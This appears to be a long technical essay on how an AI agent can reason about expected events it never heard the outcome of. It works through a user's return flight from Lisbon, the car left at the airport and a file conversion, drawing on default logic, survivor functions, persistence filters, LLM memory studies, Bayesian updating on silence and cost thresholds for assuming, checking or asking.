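The modeller can add the condition that the battery was sound, but must then also rule out a lost parking ticket, a flat tyre, a barrier that won't open, a friend who offers a lift from arrivals, and so on without end. This is the qualification problem, and it affects every rule so far, because each contains some version of "unless something prevents it".

The usual solution is to let the agent assume that there is no obstacle until it learns of one. An agent that had to rule out every possible obstacle would never finish checking, so it would never conclude that anyone came home. But if the modeller left obstacles out of the rule, the agent would go on believing that someone had come home even after it learned of a strike. *Perceptual Reasoning* proposes this general kind of solution to the qualification problem, within Pollock's system of defeasible reasons.

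The normal default above is still too hard to block. It gives way only to information implying that the user did *not* fly, and a strike at Lisbon airport on 17 June doesn't imply that. Some flights usually operate during a strike, and the user may have been on one. A strike is an undercutting defeater, because it only makes the plan a poor sign of the return. So the rule's "in the absence of" clause has to mention obstacles as well as denials:

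If an event was scheduled for a time that has now passed, the agent should conclude that it happened at that time, unless the agent has information that it did not happen then or that there was an obstacle to it.

Separate short rules can then state what counts as an obstacle to a flight, such as a strike, a closed airport, a lost passport, or an illness the user mentioned on the 16th. The modeller can add more of these rules without changing the main one, and a language model can probably recognise many obstacles that nobody wrote down.

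When an agent can't assume that an expected event happened, it shouldn't fall back on its earlier belief. If the strike stops the agent from adding the return flight to its list of events, the event calculus again implies that the user is in Lisbon, because the list no longer contains anything that ends the stay. That conclusion is no better supported than the conclusion that the user flew home, which the strike undermined. The agent should mark the flight as *passed, outcome unknown* and assume neither that the user is still in Lisbon nor that they are home.

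A strike on 17 June gives the agent good reason to doubt that the user flew that day, but little reason to doubt that they were back by 1 July, since airlines rebook stranded passengers and few people stay away for two extra weeks because of a one-day strike. If the agent only needs to know whether the user is home, it should assume only that they were back by 1 July.

The absence of a known obstacle also means little when the agent couldn't have learned of one. An agent with no access to news or flight data never hears of strikes, so it satisfies the absence clause even on the day of a strike. Checking the airline's status page makes the clause more informative.

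### How often plans come off

The Stanford entry's motives for ignoring a possible obstacle include a feeling for what is normal, as well as improbability. The two can come apart. It is normal to attend a medical appointment, but patients miss them often enough that "normal" is a poor guide to any particular one. Expected events fall into a rough order by how much has to go right, with the best supported first:

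| Kind of expected event | Example | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process | milk left out for a week goes sour | somebody interferes first |
| Automated job | a nightly backup runs | a crash, an expired password, a full disk |
| Institutional schedule | a flight departs | weather, strikes, staff shortages |
| Personal appointment | a patient attends a check-up | any of the above on the way there, or the person forgets or reschedules |
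| Stated intention | a user means to start running | the person doesn't get round to it |

A general failure rate isn't useful for physical processes, which fail only when something intervenes, or for automated jobs, which vary too much between systems. A well-run backup may fail once a year, while a badly configured one may fail every night. The agent should estimate a job's failure rate from that job's history. Most jobs leave a log, so the agent can usually read the result instead of assuming it.

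Among institutional schedules, air travel has good statistics. The US Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* shows that the large US airlines it covers cancelled about 2.7% of their scheduled domestic flights in 2022 and about 1.3% in 2023. The rate roughly halved in a year, and a storm or a strike can push it far higher on a given day. These figures cover domestic American flights, not flights from Lisbon. They also count flights rather than passengers, and a traveller can miss a plane that leaves on time or get home a day late after a cancellation.

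Appointments fail far more often. Dantas, Fleck and colleagues (2018), in *No-Shows in Appointment Scheduling*, reviewed 105 studies of medical appointments and found an average no-show rate of 23%, ranging from about 13% in Oceania to 43% in Africa. Clinics with many missed appointments have more reason to study them, so the average may be too high. The check-up that Su and colleagues describe was booked for 6 May, and there has been no word since. At the average rate, an agent that recorded such check-ups as attended would be wrong nearly one time in four, and more often once appointments moved by the clinic or the patient are counted.

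Stated intentions are even less reliable. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) estimate that people carry out about half of their intentions. Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 47 experimental tests also found a gap: interventions that raised people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed their behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations. Much of this research concerns health behaviour such as exercise, which is easier to intend than to do, so the figure of one half doesn't apply to everything a user says they'll do.

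"Back on the 17th" is worded as an intention, but an airline's timetable probably supports it, along with a job, a home and a car in paid parking. The drive home has strong support for similar reasons. An agent should therefore classify an expected event by what makes it likely to happen, not by how the user worded it. If the user had written "back on the 17th, and then I'm finally going to learn Portuguese", the agent would have much better grounds for assuming that the user had returned than that they had started learning Portuguese.

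### Happening is not finishing

Some expected events are already under way when the agent last hears of them. Suppose the user wrote on 10 June, "I'm writing the quarterly report." On 1 July, the agent can conclude that the user was writing the report, but not that they wrote it, since they may have abandoned it. If the user had been *running* on 10 June, the agent could conclude that they ran. Linguists call this contrast the *imperfective paradox*. Running is an *activity*, any part of which is itself running, whereas writing a report is an *accomplishment*, an event with an end point that the writer may never reach. *Modeling progress* (Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2022) describes accomplishments as a series of stages leading to a culmination, after which the event can't develop any further.

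The linguist David Dowty explained the paradox with *inertia worlds*, the ways things could go if events ran their course without interruption. "She was writing a report" is true if she finishes the report in every inertia world. The actual world may not be an inertia world, but applying the occurrence default amounts to assuming that it is one for the event in question. An agent that applies the default to an unfinished accomplishment assumes both that the work continued and that it was completed.

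The message about the trip can be misread in the same way. The user wrote "Flying to Lisbon" in the departure car park, so the phrase states an arrangement, not a flight in progress. It doesn't entail that the flight ever began.

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make this distinction, using 400 pairs of sentences, 100 in each of four conditions. In one condition, a carpenter "was building a gazebo", and the model had to judge whether the carpenter built it. The correct answer was "unknown". In another, a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on, and the correct answer was "false". The other two used activities such as running, for which the correct answer was "true" with or without an interruption. The basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician and make no common-sense assumptions.

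Six of the seven open-weight models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged 94% to 100% of the uninterrupted accomplishments complete. The seventh, Qwen2.5, judged 53% complete. This alone might show only a failure to follow the instruction, because gazebos usually do get finished and a model that applied the occurrence default would answer the same way. The interrupted cases are more damaging, because the models still judged 46% to 75% of those events complete. The same sentence stated the obstacle, yet this did not reliably block the occurrence default. Verbs of creation such as "build" were hardest, with an average accuracy of 18% on interrupted events, against 46% for verbs of motion such as "cross".

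Prompts that encouraged doubt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. When Ma and Miyao had the models first imagine three ways the event could have been interrupted, Llama-3.1 got 97% of the uninterrupted accomplishments right but none of the uninterrupted activities. It would not even conclude that people who were running had run. Using a larger model helped more. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged every uninterrupted accomplishment complete, while the 32-billion-parameter model correctly left 91% of them open. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

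Han and Sun disputed the diagnosis later in 2026 in *The Imperfective Paradox Is Not Necessarily in Large Language Models*. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that their reanalysis traces some of the apparent errors to how answers map onto labels and to differences in vocabulary between test items, and uses pairs of sentences with matched words instead. If that is right, part of the measured bias toward completion comes from the test. These flaws would not be enough to explain why a model that reads about the storm still accepts that the gazebo was finished.

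A third study supports the worry about measurement. Jhang (2026), in *From Imperfective Paradox to Moorean Absurdity*, put similar questions to a single model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways. Asked directly for the probability that an uninterrupted accomplishment was completed, the model gave 95% or more for 89% of the 80 items. That share fell to 26% when the model reasoned first, and to 1% when it gave five estimates, which Jhang averaged. For uninterrupted activities, the model chose the right label every time when it answered directly, but only 9% of the time when it reasoned first, mostly because it answered "unknown". Anyone building an agent on such a model should test the exact prompt the agent will use on finished, unfinished and interrupted events together, because a prompt that seems suitably cautious about accomplishments, such as building a gazebo, may fail on activities, such as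 running.

The agent's notes also have to preserve the wording until the agent needs it. Panthi and colleagues gave three models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida" to store as notes. In 210 of 381 pairs, the models changed the first form to a plain present like "The user works at Corvida" and left the second as it was. They never did the reverse. A later reader of such a note misses a sign that the situation was temporary or still under way.

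### When the assumption is reasonable

An agent may reasonably assume an unobserved event under these conditions:

- Events of that kind usually go ahead, judged by a measured rate for a similar population if there is one.
- Whatever the event depended on was in place. A return flight needs an outward one.
- The agent knows of no obstacle, and has looked somewhere an obstacle would show up.
- If the event has an end point, there is reason to think that it finished as well as started.
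- The agent assumes no more than the task requires, such as "back by 1 July" instead of "flew on the 17th".

Someone could accept all five conditions and still hold that an agent should leave every unreported outcome open. Their best argument is that the agent has learned nothing about the return since 10 June, so if it wouldn't have written "the user returned on the 17th" in advance, it shouldn't write it now. The conditions are also hard to apply reliably, because agents can't see most obstacles, good rates exist for few kinds of event, and each assumed event supports the next, so that an assumed flight leads to an assumed drive, an evening at home and a week back at work. Wrong assumptions are also harder to fix than open outcomes are to settle. A single question can settle an open outcome at any time, but an agent that believes it already knows has no reason to ask.

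This argument is mostly right about what the agent should *record*. The case for the occurrence default doesn't require the agent to write down that the flight took place, and the accurate status for the return is still "passed, outcome unknown". But the argument is too strong as a limit on what the agent may *use*, because an agent that made no assumptions about unreported events couldn't rely on any earlier fact, not even the user's name. The agent also has to guess even if it leaves the return open. If the user asks for somewhere to eat tonight, it must suggest restaurants in some city, and home is a far better guess than Lisbon.

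So for the restaurant, the agent can tentatively assume that the user has returned, because a wrong guess would do little harm and the user would correct it at once. It has less reason to assume that the car is home too, since that requires a second unreported event and a battery that worked.

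## Step 3: put a probability on it, and weigh the silence

The car is back at the user's house only if the flight home and the drive from the airport both happened, and nobody reported either. An agent that reasons with defaults can assume both events, one or neither, but it can't record that the drive is a little less certain than the flight. Even with Pollock's weakening reasons, it still either draws a conclusion or doesn't. An agent that uses probabilities can lower its estimate from 0.99 to 0.62 to 0.07 and act differently at each value.

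### Survivor functions

*Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1988) points out that an all-or-nothing persistence rule can leave an agent believing a fact forever, as the event calculus did with the user's stay in Lisbon. *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) gives the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train and can easily predict that it will be gone the next day, but not who will take it or when.

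Dean and Kanazawa therefore replaced the single persistence default with a separate rule for each kind of fluent, taking up a suggestion of McDermott's. Each rule contains a *survivor function*, which gives the probability that a fact still holds a given time after it was last known to hold. The simplest one is exponential:

S(d) = exp(−λ × d)

Here d is the time since the fact was last known to hold, and λ is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the fact ends, given that it has lasted so far. The *half-life*, the time it takes the probability to fall to one half, is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ. A constant hazard rate means that a fact's age doesn't affect its chance of ending, so a car that has been parked for three weeks is as likely to leave tomorrow as one that parked this morning.

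Dean and Kanazawa built their system for a robot foreman in a factory, which has to load trucks before their drivers get impatient and leave. In one of their examples, the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes. That makes λ about 0.21 per hour and the half-life about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The foreman may not know exactly when a truck arrived. If f(z) is the probability density of its arriving at time z, the probability that it is at the dock at time t is

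π(t) = ∫ f(z) × exp(−λ(t − z)) dz, over all z up to t.

For each moment the truck could have arrived, the system multiplies the probability that the truck arrived then by the probability that it has stayed since, and adds up the products.

Some events end a fact at a more or less predictable time, as when the store closes and the trucks go. Dean and Kanazawa add a factor for such an event, whose timing has the density g:

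π(t) = ∫ f(z) × exp(−λ(t − z)) × [1 − ∫ g(w) dw] dz, with the inner integral running from z to t.

The bracket is the probability that the ending event has not happened between the truck's arrival and time t. It is the probabilistic counterpart of the event calculus's "clipped". Dean and Kanazawa warn that the decay term and g tend to count the same departures twice. If the foreman estimated λ from records in which many trucks left at closing time, the decay term already includes those departures, and g then counts them again.

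### The car, with and without the schedule

Suppose an agent has a generic rule that the location of a parked car has a half-life of 30 days. The numbers in this example are invented. The hazard rate is 0.693 / 30, or 0.0231 per day. By 1 July, 21 days have passed since the user parked, so the probability that the car is still at the airport is exp(−0.0231 × 21), or 0.62.

Now suppose the agent uses what it knows about the trip. It puts the probability that the user had returned by 1 July at 0.95, allowing for the measured flight failure rates in Step 2 and for changed plans. If the user returned, the probability that they collected the car is 0.98. The probability that the car has left the airport is therefore 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, which leaves about 0.07 that it is still there. Of that, 0.05 is the chance that the user is still away, and about 0.02 is the chance that they came home without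 the car.

The two methods start from the same note but give different answers about where the car probably is. A comparison across dates shows that changing the half-life doesn't resolve the difference. The last column uses a half-life of 5.4 days, chosen to match the trip model on 1 July.

| Date | Model of the trip | 30-day half-life | 5.4-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | about 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
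| 16 June | about 1 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 1 July | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

With the shorter half-life, the agent thinks on 16 June that the car has probably gone, although the only person likely to move it is in Lisbon. The car's chance of leaving is close to zero for a week and then very high for a day or so. A constant hazard rate can't represent that pattern, so an agent that knows the return date but uses a generic decay curve ignores the most useful thing the user said.

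Multiplying the two answers (0.62 × 0.07 = 0.04) would also be wrong. If the 30-day figure came from ordinary parked cars, it already includes owners driving them away, so the product would count those departures twice. To avoid this, an agent could follow Dean and Kanazawa, who used only trucks that left without being loaded to estimate how long drivers will wait. The agent could estimate a rate for theft and towing alone, and leave collection by the owner to the model of the trip.

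Dean and Kanazawa knew that the exponential curve has the wrong shape for many facts. People are often nearly sure at first that a truck is still waiting, and their confidence drops fastest around the average waiting time, whereas an exponential curve drops fastest at the start. Dean and Kanazawa show how this can mislead a planner choosing which of two trucks to load first. Under the exponential curve, both trucks soon have about the same low chance of still being there later, so it hardly matters which one waits. But the truck that arrived last has the better chance of being there now, so the planner loads it first and the driver who has waited longest has to keep waiting.

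Their remedy was a *delay*, an initial period when the probability doesn't fall at all. For the Lisbon car, a delay of seven days followed by a steep fall would work well if the agent gets the seven days from the user's return date. A delay learned from other people's trips would be too short for some users and too long for others. Dean and Kanazawa also note that an abrupt drop in a learned survivor function is a good sign that the system has left out an event. In their example, many trucks leave after the factory announces that it closes in 15 minutes, so the announcement should have its own rule. A planned return should have one for the same reason.

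### The persistence filter

Robots have a similar problem when they map a building in which people move the furniture. Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016), in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, combined survivor functions with evidence from an unreliable sensor. Their *persistence filter* estimates the probability that a feature, such as a chair, is still where the robot first saw it. It needs three inputs:

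- a prior over how long the feature will last, from which the survivor function S follows;
- the probability of a missed detection, P_M, in which the robot looks at a feature that is there and doesn't detect it;
- the probability of a false alarm, P_F, in which the robot detects a feature that has gone.

While the robot isn't looking, the probability that the feature is still there falls in proportion to the survivor function S. A probability of b at time t₁ becomes b × S(t₂) / S(t₁) at time t₂. When the robot looks, it applies Bayes' rule. A detection multiplies the odds by (1 − P_M) / P_F, and a failure to detect the feature multiplies them by P_M / (1 − P_F). Each update takes the same small amount of time, however many looks the robot has already taken.

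When both error rates are 0.2, as in one of Rosen and colleagues' illustrations, each failure to detect the chair divides the odds that it is still there by four. A belief of 0.90 drops to 0.69 after one miss and to 0.36 after an immediate second miss. The robot therefore keeps the chair on its map after the first miss but deletes it if the misses continue.

The same reading can lead to different conclusions, depending on the prior. Suppose the agent can see a car park's web page that lists parked cars, and the page is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. The page lists the user's car as parked on 1 July. An agent that started from the 30-day half-life raises its probability that the car is there from 0.62 to 0.94. An agent that started from the model of the trip raises it only from 0.07 to 0.40, and should suspect that the page is wrong.

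Rosen and colleagues allow the hazard rate to vary over time, so the survival curve need not be exponential. If Λ(t) is the total hazard accumulated by time t, the survivor function is exp(−Λ(t)). In their example, an office that closes overnight has a high hazard by day and none at night. For the Lisbon car, the modeller would set the hazard near zero until 17 June and make it accumulate to about 2.7 by 1 July, because exp(−2.7) is 0.07. They advise using a constant hazard rate when the modeller knows little, since any other choice implies that some times are riskier than others. If even the rate is unknown, the filter can average over all rates between a very low and a very high one.

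Rosen and colleagues tested the filter in simulation against an estimator that always accepts the latest reading. The filter with the correct prior had the lowest error throughout. With the general-purpose prior, it usually beat the simple estimator too, except where the sensor made few mistakes or the robot seldom came back to look. Both versions of the filter were clearly better than the simple estimator at deciding when to delete a feature from the map. An agent that hears from a user every three weeks is much like a robot that seldom returns. It gains little from a generic decay curve, so the quality of its prior matters more.

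The original filter also assumes that a feature never returns once it disappears. *Perpetua* (2025) extends the filter to features that disappear and reappear. An agent would need this for a user who flies every month and leaves the car in the same car park each time.

### A lifetime for each type of fact

Several LLM memory systems from 2026 give each type of fact its own decay rate. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts what users say into ten categories, plus one for everything else. Identity has the longest half-life, 19 days, followed by interests at 14, preferences at 6 and logistics at 4.

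Mullick and Tüzün use the weights from these half-lives, along with several others, to rank notes when the system decides which ones the model should see. The half-lives are not estimates of how long the facts stay true. An agent that read the weights as probabilities would doubt its users' names within a month. It would also give "works at Google" a probability of 0.46 after 21 days, although far fewer than half of people change employers every three weeks.

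For logistics and obligations, the system also stores the date of the event. A deadline gains weight as it approaches, and a filter removes past events unless the question is about the past. Mullick and Tüzün tested the system on *LifecycleBench*, a set of 516 questions they wrote about 40 invented people. It passed 88% of the questions on expired logistics, while Mem0, a memory system that keeps all facts in one flat collection, passed 65%. Over the whole benchmark, 13.0% of the system's answers contained confabulation, compared with 32.2% of Mem0's, and 31.2% were correct, compared with 18.6%. The system also declined to answer more often (42.1% of the time, compared with 28.7%).

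The categories may matter less than these results suggest. Mullick and Tüzün removed them and kept three generic mechanisms: newer values replace older ones, dated events expire, and retracted statements disappear. The share of correct answers hardly changed, but confabulation rose from 12.0% to 24.2%. On BEAM, a benchmark from other researchers, the categories led to 10 to 13 more correct answers out of 280 but did not reliably reduce confabulation. A version with all the lifetime mechanisms switched off scored slightly higher than the full system, mainly because the full system sometimes discarded a current value as if it had been replaced.

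Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, store facts in a small set of extra weights attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A controller decides how strongly to write each fact and how fast its weights shrink towards zero. Once they have shrunk far enough, the model should answer "Unknown". The tests measure whether the model recalls a fact while it is valid and abstains after it expires.

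On 15 simulated users the controller had not seen in training, the system averaged 0.56 accuracy across five types of fact. Plain retrieval from stored notes scored 0.50, and the best method that tries never to forget scored 0.42. A version of the system that received the true lifetimes reached 0.65. In a variant with ideal storage allocation, replacing the separate decay rates with a single one lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.48. No single rate suits both lasting facts, such as a user's profession, and short-lived ones, such as what they had for lunch. With the single rate, the model almost never abstained on short-lived facts that had expired.

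The system did worse on stable facts, scoring 0.40 against 0.60 for the method that never forgets. Short-lived facts shared storage with long-lived ones and overwrote their decay rates. Storing long-lived facts separately recovered much of the loss but doubled the size of the memory.

*Caching for the Future* (2026) also sets each memory's decay rate based on its content. Without decay, the system lost most of its advantage on questions at intervals it had not encountered before. The gains were smaller with stronger models, and the system did worse than competing systems on tasks that require consolidating facts.

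The type of a fact is a weak guide to how long it stays true. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that the content of a fact alone could explain at most 36% of the variation in its stability, because the same fact can last for one user and not for another. "The car is in a car park" stays true for hours at a supermarket, a week on this trip and perhaps years if the user rents a space.

An agent is right to abstain once a note about yesterday's lunch expires, because the note doesn't show what the user ate next. But the note about the trip shows where the user meant to go next. An agent that drops "in Lisbon" on 17 June and answers "Unknown" from then on avoids a stale belief, but it also gives up a conclusion with a probability of 0.95.

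### Silence as evidence

The user wrote on 1 July and didn't mention the trip. That silence is a kind of observation, but a survivor function leaves it out because it assumes there were no observations in the three weeks since 10 June.

Let p be the probability, before the agent considers the silence, that the expected event happened. Let s₁ be the probability of silence if it happened and s₀ the probability of silence if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives

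P(happened | silence) = p × s₁ / (p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀).

Someone who came home two weeks ago and wants help with a formula has little reason to bring up the holiday, so let s₁ be 0.9. Someone stuck in Lisbon or ill has more reason to mention it, though many still wouldn't, so let s₀ be 0.6. The probability that the user returned becomes 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.03), or about 0.97. That is only slightly higher than the earlier 0.95, because silence was likely in either case.

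Now suppose the agent started a file conversion that succeeds 95% of the time. When the job succeeds, it sends the agent a message 99% of the time. When it crashes, it sends nothing, because the program that sends the message is no longer running. The message is long overdue. The probability of silence is 0.01 after a success and 1 after a crash, so the probability of success becomes 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.05), or about 0.16. The initial probability of success was 0.95, as in the trip, but the agent should now think the job probably failed.

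Writing the rule in odds makes the difference easy to see. The odds that the event happened are multiplied by s₁ / s₀. For both the trip and the job, the odds start at 19 to 1. The trip multiplies them by 1.5 and the job by 0.01. Other arrangements give other answers:

| What the agent would have heard | Silence if it happened (s₁) | Silence if it didn't (s₀) | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
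| A user might mention a trip that went wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| A job reports success but can't report a crash | 0.01 | 1 | 0.16 |
| A job reports 99% of failures and no successes | 1 | 0.01 | above 0.99 |
| No report of any kind can reach the agent | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Silence raises the probability of an event only if silence is more likely when the event happened than when it didn't. To interpret silence, an agent therefore needs a model of who would have reported what. "No news is good news" is correct for the third arrangement and badly wrong for the second.

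The model also has to include time. If the conversion usually takes an hour, silence after ten minutes is nearly certain whether or not the job will succeed, and the agent should stay at about 0.95. Similarly, the user's silence on 12 June is no evidence about a flight on 17 June. It also matters whether anyone had an occasion to report. On 30 June the user hadn't written for nearly three weeks, but a happy traveller and a stranded one might be equally unlikely to write to a spreadsheet assistant. The user could have mentioned a problem in the message of 1 July, so the fact that they didn't is some evidence that there wasn't one.

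### Who would have reported what

Robert Moore described reasoning from silence in a paper on nonmonotonic logic included in Moore (1985), *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*. Nobody ever told Moore that he has no older brother, but he believes it because he would know about an older brother if he had one, and he knows of none. Moore calls this *autoepistemic* reasoning because it relies on what the reasoner knows about their own knowledge. He contrasts it with a default inference to a similar conclusion from the premises that most MIT graduates are eldest sons and that he is an MIT graduate.

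The occurrence default is an inference of the second kind, from the premises that most planned flights take place and that this flight was planned. "If the flight had been cancelled, I would have heard" is an inference of the first kind. In Bayes' rule, the default supplies p, and the autoepistemic premise supplies s₀. In Moore's own case, s₀ is zero because he could not have an older brother and never hear of him. Silence then makes it certain that he has no older brother, whatever p was.

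Moore also found that logicians had been confusing the two. McDermott and Doyle had written a rule that every bird can fly unless its flying would contradict what the reasoner can infer. They meant that most birds can fly, but Moore pointed out that the rule implies that the only birds that can't fly are those the reasoner can infer can't fly. Similarly, if an agent's designer writes the occurrence default as a fixed truth, it implies that the only plans that fail are those the agent knows have failed, which is false for the crashed job.

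The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, writing in the Illinois Times, calls this inference the "no news shortcut". Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely conclude that it hasn't. A friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but news outlets had given it little coverage. According to Goldberg, the shortcut assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that reporters are competent and get their findings published, and that the reports reach the person relying on them.

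An agent's designer can turn those assumptions into numbers. For each possible reporter, let k be the probability that it finds out about the outcome, r the probability that it then sends a report, and c the probability that the report reaches the agent. If the reporters act independently, the probability of silence is the product of (1 − k × r × c) over all of them. In the file conversion, r is 0.99 after a success and 0 after a crash, and the calculation above assumed that c was 1. If one message in ten gets lost, c is 0.9. The probability of silence after a success then rises from 0.01 to 0.109, and the probability of success given silence rises from 0.16 to 0.67, which changes the conclusion from "probably failed" to "probably succeeded".

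*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2003) explains why an agent must consider how a report was produced. Three prisoners, a, b and c, know that the jailer will execute two of them, so prisoner a puts his own chance of execution at 2/3. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says "b". Prisoner a reasons that either he or c will be spared, and lowers his estimate to 1/2. But he knew before asking that the jailer could always name somebody, so merely hearing a name shouldn't reassure him.

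The answer depends on the jailer's *protocol*, meaning what he would have said in each possible situation. If a is to be spared, the jailer can name either b or c. Suppose he chooses by tossing a coin. The probability that a is spared and the jailer says "b" is then 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probability that c is spared and the jailer says "b" is 1/3, because b is the only name he can give. So once he says "b", a's chance of being spared is 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, the same as before. But if the jailer avoids saying "b" whenever he can, hearing "b" means that c will be spared and a will die.

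Grünwald and Halpern call the mistake *naive conditioning*. The reasoner removes the possibilities that the message rules out, rescales the rest, and ignores how the message came about. They show that this gives the right answer only if the message was equally probable under every possibility it leaves open, which is seldom true. Silence on 1 July leaves both possibilities open, so an agent that conditions naively removes nothing and stays at 0.95 for both the trip and the file conversion, implicitly assuming that s₁ equals s₀.

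### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody measured the 0.95, the 0.9 or the 0.6. An agent that computes 0.97 from them may look more precise than one that assumes the user is home, but it knows no more. Grünwald and Halpern concede that the probabilities in a protocol are often unclear, such as how often the jailer would say "b" when he has a choice. A language model's own estimates don't solve this problem, since Jhang found in the tests described in Step 2 that the same model's probabilities changed drastically depending on how the question was asked.

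The objection is right that the second decimal place means nothing, but an agent that doesn't write these numbers down still uses them implicitly. The persistence default amounts to a hazard rate of zero, the occurrence default to a p near 1, and ignoring silence to a ratio of exactly 1. These are guesses too, and writing them down at least lets somebody criticise them. For the file conversion, a ratio of 1 is a bad guess.

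Rough numbers are often enough, and it is easy to check when they are. Silence would lower the probability that the user has returned from 0.95 to below 0.90 only if it were more than twice as likely from a user who hadn't come back as from one who had, which is hard to believe. If the agent leaves s₁ at 0.9 and varies s₀ from 0.3 to 1, the probability stays between 0.94 and 0.98, and every value in that range supports the same restaurant recommendation. For the file conversion, the conclusion changes if more than about 5% of success messages go missing, so the designer needs to measure that rate instead of guessing it.

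Some of the numbers can come from data. Dean and Kanazawa's system learned its survivor functions by recording how long each truck stayed. If it has seen n trucks, the probability that a truck is still there drops by 1/n at each recorded departure time. Their cruder shortcut fits an exponential curve by setting its half-life equal to the average stay beyond the delay. This makes the half-life too long, because an exponential curve's half-life is only about 69% of its average. An agent rarely sees when a fact stops being true, so its records will be worse than the foreman's.

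Robot researchers have since moved from setting survival priors by hand to predicting them for each object. *PreSIST* (2026) gets them from a model that interprets images and text. *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) learns them from the recorded histories of similar-looking objects. It also reports *calibration*, which measures whether predictions rated 0.7 come true about 70% of the time. An agent that stores its forecasts about users' plans could check its own calibration when users later mention how a trip or an appointment went, though users who mention the outcome may not be typical.

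When the reporting protocol is unknown and can't be measured, *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for updating without assuming a particular one. A simpler method is to calculate the probability under each plausible protocol. If the share of lost messages could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, the probability that the file conversion succeeded is between 0.16 and 0.67. That range is too wide to justify either resending the file or telling the user it is ready, but the agent can find out immediately by checking whether the converted file is in the output folder.

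## Step 4: choose between assuming, checking and asking

By the end of Step 3, the agent estimates a 0.97 probability that the user is home. Whether that is high enough depends on what the agent is about to do.

### The cost threshold

Let W be the cost of acting on an assumption that turns out to be false, and C the cost of finding out first. An agent that assumes the user is home loses W whenever the user is somewhere else, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. An agent that finds out pays C every time and avoids the mistake. Assuming is therefore better when

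(1 − p) × W < C, or equivalently p > 1 − C / W.

One short question to the user costs 1, and W is measured in the same unit. Suppose the user had also asked the agent to pay a house-sitter's final bill once the user was back, and had planned to take a tablet this morning. The agent's probability that the user took the tablet is also 0.97. All the costs are invented.

| What the agent might do on the assumption | W | Threshold for p | Expected loss at p = 0.97 | Better choice |
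|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write "welcome back" | 1 | 0 | 0.03 | assume |
| Suggest a restaurant near the user's home | 10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | assume |
| Pay the house-sitter | 100 | 0.99 | 3 | ask |
| Advise on a medicine dose | 1,000 | 0.999 | 30 | ask |

The belief is equally strong in every row. That is strong enough for small talk or a restaurant, but too weak for a payment or a dose.

The formula covers only one kind of mistake, though. An agent can also wrongly assume that an event did not happen. If that mistake causes a loss of V, the expected loss from assuming the event did not happen is p × V, and finding out is the best choice when p lies between C / V and 1 − C / W. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two such thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two,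 and treat without further tests above the upper one.

The two thresholds also show why the agent in Step 3 should check on its file conversion, whose probability of success, p, was between 0.16 and 0.67. Suppose the loss is 10 for announcing a file that isn't ready, 2 for converting a finished file again, and 0.1 for looking in the output folder. The agent should then look whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.99, which covers the whole uncertain range.

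Software designers have used this reasoning for decades. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. Its thresholds could change with circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in other work, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one.

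### Six possible responses

An agent has more options than assuming and asking:

| Response | Example on 1 July | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the assumption silently | Write "welcome back" | A mistake would cost almost nothing |
| Act and state the assumption | "Assuming you're back home, try these three places" | The user can correct the agent before any harm is done |
| Give an answer that works either way | "Your sunglasses are probably in the car" | The task doesn't depend on what happened |
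| Look it up with a tool | Check whether the flight of 17 June landed | A cheap tool can settle most of the doubt |
| Ask the user | "Are you back from Lisbon?" | A mistake would be costly and the user knows the answer |
| Decline | Say that it can't tell whether the user took the tablet | A mistake would be very costly and nobody can settle the matter |

An agent should first look for an answer that works either way, because then the probability doesn't matter. The spreadsheet formula and the answer about the sunglasses are both examples. The sunglasses answer is equally good whether the car is at home or at the airport.

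If the answer does depend on where the user is, stating the assumption is usually better than acting silently. Suppose that reading the extra words is a loss of 0.05 to the user, that nine users in ten notice a wrong assumption, and that correcting it is a loss of 2. For the restaurant, the expected loss from stating the assumption is then 0.05 + 0.03 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10), or about 0.13, compared with 0.30 for acting silently and 1 for asking. Stating the assumption doesn't help with the house-sitter if the user reads it after the money has gone.

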